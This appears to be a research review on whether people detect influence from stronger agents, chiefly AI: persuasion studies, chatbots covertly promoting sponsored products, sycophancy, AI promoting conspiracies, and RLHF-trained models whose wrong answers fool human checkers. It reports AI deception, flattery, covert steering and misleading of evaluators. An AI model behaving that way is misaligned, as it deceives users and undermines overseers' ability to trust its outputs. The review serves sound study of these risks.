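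Of the players, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% liked the delegate best. But groups made significantly larger total gains only with the delegate, because players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the suggested trades were better than their own, like the weaker students who graded grammar tests. They may also have just wanted to stay in control. When some players used the delegate, players trading without help gained 21.6% more, so the stronger agent wasn't exploiting anyone.

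People can lose money without knowing why even when nobody out-reasons them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people who played in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all of them were human, and nobody could see their own label. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less.

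Most of that gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion, and it appeared even in deals that all three players accepted. A player with the AI label might have noticed a run of poor offers and blamed her own bargaining or a greedy opponent. She could have seen from her earnings that she was losing, but not that the cause was the label on somebody else's screen. The result also complicates comparisons between human and AI negotiators. If people offer less to anything they think is an AI, an AI has to bargain better than a person to earn the same amount.

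### Taking advice from a stronger player

Unlike a negotiator, who knows that the other side wants a different outcome, someone taking advice may not know whether the adviser is on their side. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying this with chess. An "oracle" here is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. A player would get advice from an oracle far better at chess than she is, knowing only the probability that it was trying to help her win rather than make her lose.

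It can make sense to follow an adviser who is probably lying. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of several doors and an oracle that recommends a door. If there are ten doors and a 15% chance that the oracle is friendly, following its advice wins 15% of the time, picking at random wins 10%, and picking any door except the one it named wins about 9%. The proposed chess games would avoid this by making hostile oracles common enough that a player does better to ignore all advice than to follow all of it. She could then benefit from advice only by telling good from bad.

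The player would choose a move before hearing the oracle's advice, then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, so that researchers could measure the oracle's influence. Researchers could also vary the probability that the oracle is friendly and see when players stop listening. If it were best to ignore any oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be worse news for people who hope to use powerful AI safely than a 20% threshold.

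A hostile oracle would have to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later. The best move in chess can look bizarre to a person, and a hostile oracle can copy anything the friendly one says, so the friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand.

In 2023 a group of volunteers tried a version of this, which they called deception chess, with human advisers. A weak player played against a computer with advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose. Everyone talked in a shared chat.

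In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 850, his advisers around 1550, and the computer perhaps 1250. Alex won, although he would have been a clear underdog on his own.

The two dishonest advisers, Adam and Aphyer, mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain Alex's trust. Adam then recommended a pawn move that was Alex's first serious mistake, and it drew little objection. The honest adviser hadn't seen the computer's best reply. A few moves later, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer argued that it was probably a plot to get the queen trapped, and Alex believed him. The queen move really was a mistake, so Aphyer's advice was better.

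Adam thought he had given himself away by suggesting a king move that everyone else considered terrible. He felt he couldn't withdraw it, because an honest adviser wouldn't give in to people he knew might be lying. By then he thought Alex had almost no trust in him. Near the end, the honest adviser found a simple way to win by giving up a pawn, but it looked so suspicious that Alex chose another move. Alex still won after the computer made more mistakes.

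Asked afterwards who had been honest, Alex put 70% on Aphyer. Adam was one of the two liars and hadn't known which of the others was lying too, but he correctly picked out the honest one, with 90% confidence. Adam was a much better player than Alex, and he had one fewer suspect to consider because he knew he was lying.

The player in the second game, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He sometimes misread their notation and played a move that nobody had suggested. At one point the honest adviser, Conor, strongly urged him to trade queens, but Max listened to the two liars, Blake and Henri. Five moves later, Blake told him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook at once. The computer then took his queen, and he lost.

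Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. When he learned that there was a second liar, he correctly named Henri with 90% confidence. Some of his certainty may have been hindsight, since he had just lost his queen by following Blake's advice. Alex trusted one of the liars and still won, whereas Max lost despite being able to identify both, at least by the end. A player who doubts an adviser still has to choose a move, and a liar who is trying to earn trust will often recommend a good move.

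Two games are too few to show how often advisers like these would succeed. The computer opponents also made basic errors and didn't set traps as a person might. But the second game suggests one way a larger skill gap could help a liar. Max couldn't follow explanations that looked more than a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to rely on general principles, and Conor found it harder to use these to show why his advice was better. Real AI advisers could outmatch the people they advise by much more than Conor outmatched Max.

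### When a liar competes with an honest adviser

People who can't judge advice may look at how it turned out. Goldman thought track records were a novice's best evidence about experts, but Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) showed how an adviser can exploit people who rely on recent results. Their paper, *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, reports seven studies with 802 people in total.

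Participants played 20 rounds of a lottery in which either black or white would win. In each round, they first chose one of two computer-controlled advisers to bet for them. Both advisers then saw the same evidence, for example that black had a 55% chance, and announced their recommendations. The honest adviser always reported the evidence truthfully. The strategic adviser did too, unless the participant had chosen its rival and the evidence was weak, in which case it confidently recommended the less likely colour.

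To see why this works, suppose a client divides her trust between the advisers and always follows the one she trusts more. Kurvers and colleagues assume that she updates her trust after each round by this rule:

new trust in adviser 1 = w₁c₁² ÷ (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

Here w₁ and w₂ are her current levels of trust, which add up to 1, and c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that each adviser gave to the colour that won. Say she has 0.6 trust in the honest adviser and 0.4 in the strategic one, and the evidence gives black a 55% chance, so the honest adviser says 55% black. If the strategic adviser agrees, her trust stays the same whichever colour wins, and she keeps ignoring it. Instead it says 75% white. If black wins, her trust in it falls to 0.12. If white wins, which has a 45% chance, her trust in it rises to 0.65 and she switches to it.

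An adviser with no followers can win a client by being right and has little to lose if it is wrong. Once it has the client, it does best to play safe by reporting the evidence more or less truthfully. The client sees an adviser who was right when the other adviser was wrong and who has given sensible advice since.

In six of the seven studies, participants became significantly more likely to choose the strategic adviser as the rounds went on. The seventh, with 45 people, found a weaker trend in the same direction. The strategy worked best when the evidence was weakest, and it worked even when participants earned the same amount whether they won or lost. Participants were generally most likely to change advisers after losing a bet that the other adviser would have won.

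When groups of five voted on which adviser to follow, the majority was about as vulnerable as individuals. Pairs who talked it over also came to favour the strategic adviser, although the researchers had thought discussion might help them recognise the trick, since it often improves reasoning.

A participant would have struggled to spot the contrarian adviser by keeping score. If the evidence is always 55% to 45%, the honest adviser will be right 5.5 times in ten on average, and the contrarian 4.5 times. A difference of one correct answer in ten lotteries looks like luck. If participants had known how weak the evidence was, they might have realised that a single lucky guess was almost no evidence of who was reliable.

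The clients lost nothing through their choice of adviser, because the strategic adviser told the truth whenever they chose it. Their choices also can't show whether any of them suspected a trick. The strategic adviser won the right to place the next bet, which an adviser with other aims could use to make a client lose.

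## Experiments on persuasion by AI

The strategic adviser in the lottery experiments could only name a colour and a probability. Current AI models can hold a conversation, and they persuade people more effectively than the strongest human persuaders researchers have compared them with. Conversations with these models are therefore a good test of whether people notice a stronger agent.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved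 them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 43 who were coached practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but this helped them slightly at most.

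In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while talking to the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI may therefore not reason better than a champion debater sentence for sentence, but it is still the stronger agent in the conversation because it can produce relevant claims faster than the other person can examine them.

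Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What people thought of the arguments that moved them

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their conversation partner, but didn't tell them whether it was a person or an AI, or ask them to guess. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger than the canvassers', said they had learned more from it, and found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to. In the policy experiments, the AI's ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points out of 100 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages.

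The high ratings seem to show some awareness of the gap, although Hackenburg and colleagues warn that they may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. But the ratings describe the partner, so someone who calls the arguments strong may still not know how much they changed her mind. She can't easily work it out afterwards, because people remember their earlier beliefs poorly.

Participants showed almost no sign of noticing when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Policy proposals have no established right answer, but many claims about them are true or false, and the researchers checked these with an automated system. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If both measures follow a bell curve, picking the more dishonest-seeming of two persuaders would identify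 the less accurate one about 52% of the time. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

An AI that misleads people can leave a better impression than one that corrects them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against it, and reported more trust in AI.

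Perhaps people enjoy having a suspicion confirmed more than having it dismissed. Whatever the reason, someone who chose which new beliefs to recheck based on how much she trusted the AI would tend to recheck the wrong ones. Later corrections reversed the effect, so these false beliefs weren't especially hard to change.

### Steering shoppers

In their e-book experiments, Salvi and colleagues directly measured people's awareness of influence. They assigned 2,012 frequent e-book readers to a search engine or to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The detection score in the last column is the share in the column before it, except that anyone who reported no bias is scored as zero.

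| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of named products that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | – | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | – | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | – | – | 35.1% |
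| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them, but a chatbot that actively promoted them more than doubled that rate. Fewer than a quarter of the shoppers who used this chatbot reported any bias, though those who did were mostly right about which books it had promoted. The main problem was therefore that shoppers didn't become suspicious, although those who did may have been the ones to whom the chatbot promoted books most clumsily.

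The figures also show that some influence must have gone unnoticed. Active promotion changed the choices of at least 34 people in 100 compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, but only 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were people whose choices changed, the chatbot steered at least another 12 without their noticing.

When the chatbot hid its intent, the same calculation is inconclusive, because the chatbot changed about 14 choices in 100 and about 15 people in 100 reported bias. But many of those 15 may have been guessing, since the detection scores imply that roughly 10 people in 100 reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

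After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had promoted it. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In all three groups that had faced active promotion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so around one in seven of those who had first kept their book changed their minds. The drop was as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so the labels apparently did not have the same effect as being told afterwards.

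Most people stood by their choice, and they may have been right to, because the sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue and so no worse on average than the others. The experiment tests whether people noticed the chatbot's influence, but it can't show whether they knew when they had chosen badly.

### Suggestions and flattery

Influence may be harder to notice when an AI helps people put their own thoughts into words than when they shop for books, which they can at least compare. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which people wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty while a program suggested biased completions. The writers' attitudes shifted towards the program's position. Most of them didn't notice, and described the suggestions as reasonable and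 balanced. Warning them beforehand made no difference, and telling them about the bias afterwards didn't undo the shift.

This debriefing failed even though corrections worked on the conspiracy theories. One explanation is that a correction gives people reasons to think the belief is false, whereas a debriefing only tells them that something influenced them. A person who has come to oppose the death penalty and now has her own arguments may see no reason to return to her earlier view.

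Requarth distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed. A writer can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions than she started with. Experience doesn't necessarily help. In an older study that Requarth cites, a manipulated listing price swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

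Flattery is another kind of influence that people tend to welcome. Researchers call an AI model *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. Compared with people who used a model that wasn't sycophantic, they also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, and these omissions may explain some of its influence.

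People can recognise flattery in somebody else's conversation. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated AI replies to imagined conflicts at work and in private life. The researchers had constructed the replies at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic, and participants' ratings of sycophancy rose with the intended level. People seem to do worse in their own conversations. Steve Rathje and colleagues conclude that people like sycophantic AI but fail to recognise it, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*. Requarth reports that participants in another experiment with sycophantic models often called them objective, fair or honest.

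These results are compatible. If a woman is already convinced she was right in a quarrel, she will think a chatbot that agrees with her is accurate, while an onlooker will think it is flattering her.

Praise may affect people even when they know it is empty. In 1997 B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The researchers repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing. According to Requarth, these players still felt better about themselves and rated their performance higher than players who got neutral feedback did.

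### Knowing that it is an AI

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

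Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI notice, and 6.3 points when people had also seen the instructions. The notice probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

These participants knew they were facing an AI, but the chatbot lost about half of its influence when they also knew what it was trying to do. Those who had read the instructions were more aware than the others that someone had tried to persuade them. They also argued back more, wrote slightly more messages and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The chatbot still moved them by 6 points, even though they were aware of the attempt.

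People might be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with one.

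This may apply only to subjects that people don't care much about. People probably defend a conspiracy theory harder than their exercise routine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study of conspiracy beliefs by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI.

### Warnings about intent

The disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was unusually complete, and a company that wanted to manipulate people would be unlikely to publish its chatbot's instructions. A general warning may work nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Participants then discussed a political question with a model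 that tried to change their view. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%.

In absolute terms, the reduction was modest, at about 2 points out of 100 in an experiment on housing policy and a little over 3 in one on 15 political questions. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue, but this gave no significant extra protection. The warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

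Halving the effect of all arguments would make people's mistaken beliefs harder to correct, as would Alexander's policy of ignoring clever arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found some evidence that good arguments still persuade people who have been warned. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had an AI model argue against it. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't substantially weaken its effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. But the AI was considerably less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoning.

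The warned group had only 132 people, but that was probably enough to detect a halving of the effect like the one in the political experiments. So warned listeners may discount one-sided advocacy on a contested question and still accept strong evidence on a factual one. That would be valuable, but this inference relies on comparing studies with different topics, models and warnings. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to test whether warnings can limit manipulation without losing the benefits of accurate AI.

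The warning about biased writing suggestions failed, and several others barely worked. The "Sponsored" labels and advance notice in the e-book experiments lowered the share of people choosing a promoted book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with three labels for chatbots that give advice on personal conflicts. The first said only that the adviser was an AI, the second said that it was sycophantic, and the third also explained how sycophancy affects people. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but didn't meaningfully reduce people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the relationship.

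In the political experiments, people faced an opponent who argued against their view, and a warning gave them a reason to argue back. In the experiments where warnings failed, the AI was helping people with something they wanted to do: choose a book, think through a quarrel or write an essay. A shopper warned that the chatbot favours some books still has to pick one, and the warning gives her no reason to think the recommended book is worse than the others. Someone whose chatbot agrees with her has nothing to argue against. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, warnings may not protect people from a misleading AI assistant, since it would also be helping them with their task.

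### Learning from an AI's mistakes

People might also grow wary through experience. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most participants chatted during the quiz with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On each question, the partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and human partners earned money for persuading the participant. Participants knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

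People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 62% when human partners did so. Overall, people chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when the partner was human.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank by about one percentage point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 at the end. The decline was steeper when Claude argued for wrong answers, at 1.6 points per question, and wasn't significant when it argued for right ones. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same pattern. The human persuaders didn't lose influence in either case.

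Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Their agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% before such an experience to 60.5% afterwards. The same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no drop. This suggests that people learned something about the AI from seeing it argue for a wrong answer, and that the fall wasn't only because people who resist one bad argument are better informed or more stubborn in general. The AI's style may also have contributed, since a later analysis found that its phrasing was much more repetitive than the humans', which could have made its tactics easier to recognise.

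In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of experience more directly by controlling how often the AI had been right. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how often students adopted the chatbot's answer in the final conversation.

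| Final question | Chatbot's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student was unsure | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Student was unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student was confident and right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to discount a chatbot that had misled them, though not completely. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In the last two rows, students started out about 95% confident in a right answer. Almost half of those in the bottom right-hand cell switched to the answer of a chatbot that had been wrong in every earlier conversation.

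Persuasion also made students much more confident without making them more accurate. On the final question in the first experiment, the share of right answers went from 51% to 47%, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76% on a scale where zero meant a pure guess. This means students went from being about 60% sure of their answers to about 88% sure. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a stronger agent can make people less aware of their errors as well as less accurate.

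The students without feedback were somewhat suspicious of the always-wrong chatbot. Asked how often the chatbot had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right chatbot a 3.0 and the always-wrong one a 4.0. But they also gave a 4.0 to the chatbot that had been right half the time, and their suspicions didn't affect their final choices. With feedback, the always-wrong chatbot's rating rose to 5.6. Even then, students thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A person might sensibly keep listening to an adviser who makes honest mistakes on hard questions, but not to one who is trying to deceive her.

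People were better at telling true arguments from false ones when they knew something about the subject. In the first conversation, before the chatbot had a track record, it argued with students about questions they felt sure of and persuaded 84% of them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions students were least sure about, true and false arguments worked equally well. This may explain why people became warier in Liu and colleagues' experiment but not in Jones and colleagues' groups without feedback. Liu's participants could answer 70% of their questions correctly on their own, so they had a fair chance of noticing when the AI was wrong. Jones's students got only 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

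### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments involve a single session in which the AI argues as hard as it can. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

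The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through such a conversation.

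Hiding the attempt also made the shopping chatbot less persuasive. Open promotion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with a chatbot that described books neutrally, while hidden promotion raised it by 14. An AI that has to avoid notice may need to argue less often and less forcefully, which limits how much people can lose without knowing it. But an economic policy may rarely come up in everyday chats, and covert influence could be stronger on subjects that users raise themselves and want help with, such as what to buy or who was right in a quarrel.

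## Experiments in which people check AI answers and advice

Most people in the persuasion experiments had no particular reason to look for the AI's mistakes. People whose job is to check an AI's answers are better placed to find them, because they expect some answers to be wrong, often have the source material, and may earn more for finding mistakes. They still accept many wrong answers when they are short of time or lack the knowledge to verify the answers themselves, though some medical specialists have done much better.

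Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF, which rewards a model for outputs that look right to people, makes the model's mistakes harder to spot. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check answers to questions about long passages. These people had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Another 10 people, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, checked programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

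Wen and colleagues trained the models with three automatic substitutes for human ratings. For the reading questions, one substitute was trained on people's ratings of similar answers, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two AI replies. For code, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

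| What the model learned from | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after RLHF | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Code: two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more of the model's outputs after training, but the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The false positive rates in the middle column cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

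The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes, so laziness doesn't explain the mistakes either. The trained model's programs were tangled and hard to read, so the programmers had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the programmer wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

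### How sure the checkers were

After the model was trained with RLHF, readers marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence. Programmers also accepted more wrong programs, but mainly with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. If so, the programmers had a useful general sense that they might be wrong, but it wouldn't have helped them choose which programs to recheck.

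The programmers' pay makes their confidence hard to interpret. A correct judgment earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a mistaken one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%. Staying at 50% earned $2. Someone guessing at random would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by staying at 50%. This supports Wen and colleagues' warning against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. The readers' pay depended only on whether they were right, so they had no financial reason either to exaggerate their confidence or to report it accurately.

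Three minutes is also too little time to read the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take most people around a quarter of an hour. The reading results therefore describe people who could look up a few details but couldn't read the whole text.

### Faults in the training

Wen and colleagues presented the misleading behaviour as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had meant to build on the study, but when they reran the training for the reading questions, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

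They traced this to the code, which cut every story to about 482 tokens before passing it to the model. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. So the model usually couldn't have learned to answer correctly. The reward model, which scored its answers, was never given the story, so it couldn't check them and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

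The code experiment had a milder version of the problem. Training cut off about a third of the programming problems partway through. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to check.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the original study's three settings, in which a model answered reading questions and was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena. They showed the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original study.

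They then hid the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to be why the original model learned so little. But the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. That pattern must have depended partly on the older model or the way it was prompted, which makes the original result look fragile.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real checkers don't have time to read everything. That is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model, although Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions it. It is a much weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer the question, because a developer who wanted correct answers would consider that a bug.

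The critique therefore seriously undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces models like these, but it does much less to weaken the claim that checkers can be misled. The evaluators had the passage and still accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers, regardless of how it had learned to write them, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback.

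We also don't know whether people would spot the corrected model's remaining errors. Suppose training cuts the number of wrong answers from 50 in 100 to 28, but raises the share of them that people accept from 47% to 70%, as in the original study. People would then accept about 20 wrong answers instead of 23. The supervisor would be slightly better off, but each remaining mistake would be harder to catch. There is some reason to expect a better result, because Wen and colleagues also trained a model directly on whether its answers were right, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

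### Asking the model to defend its answer

Unlike Wen's evaluators, the management consultants in a study described by Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* could question the model. The consultants, who worked at Boston Consulting Group, used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) says the study included 244 consultants. Walsh's account covers 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers and whose conversations contained 4,339 prompts.

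When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 usually defended its original recommendation. It first added more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their input and assured them that it was making an effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave people large amounts of data they hadn't asked for. In one reply it apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data.

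Goldman thought a novice could learn something from seeing which expert can answer objections. That evidence is worth little if a model can produce a fluent answer to any objection, whether or not its conclusion is right. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, and companies to have a separate AI system criticise the first one's output. Either would give the consultant some evidence from outside the model being checked.

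The education writer Stephen Downes is unimpressed by the study. He notes that GPT-4 dates from 2023, doubts that the task has a correct answer, and says that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. His doubt about the task is the most serious objection, because without a correct answer nobody can say when the model should have backed down. A model that gave in to every objection would be no easier to check, since it would abandon its correct answers too. Knowing which tactics the model used also doesn't show how often they worked. The study is best read as evidence that arguing with a model is a poor way to test it, though newer models may respond differently.

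### Longer explanations make people more confident

The extra material GPT-4 tends to add would matter less if it helped people judge the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each person saw 40 answers from an AI model, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all weak by current standards. They answered between 50% and 63% of the chosen questions correctly.

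Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones using AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' normal explanations had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers.

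In a second set of experiments, each person saw explanations of three lengths, which varied from question to question. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The rest were a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident with short explanations than with the single sentence, and most confident with long ones. This was true for right and wrong answers alike, so the long explanations didn't help people tell them apart. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, which is no real difference.

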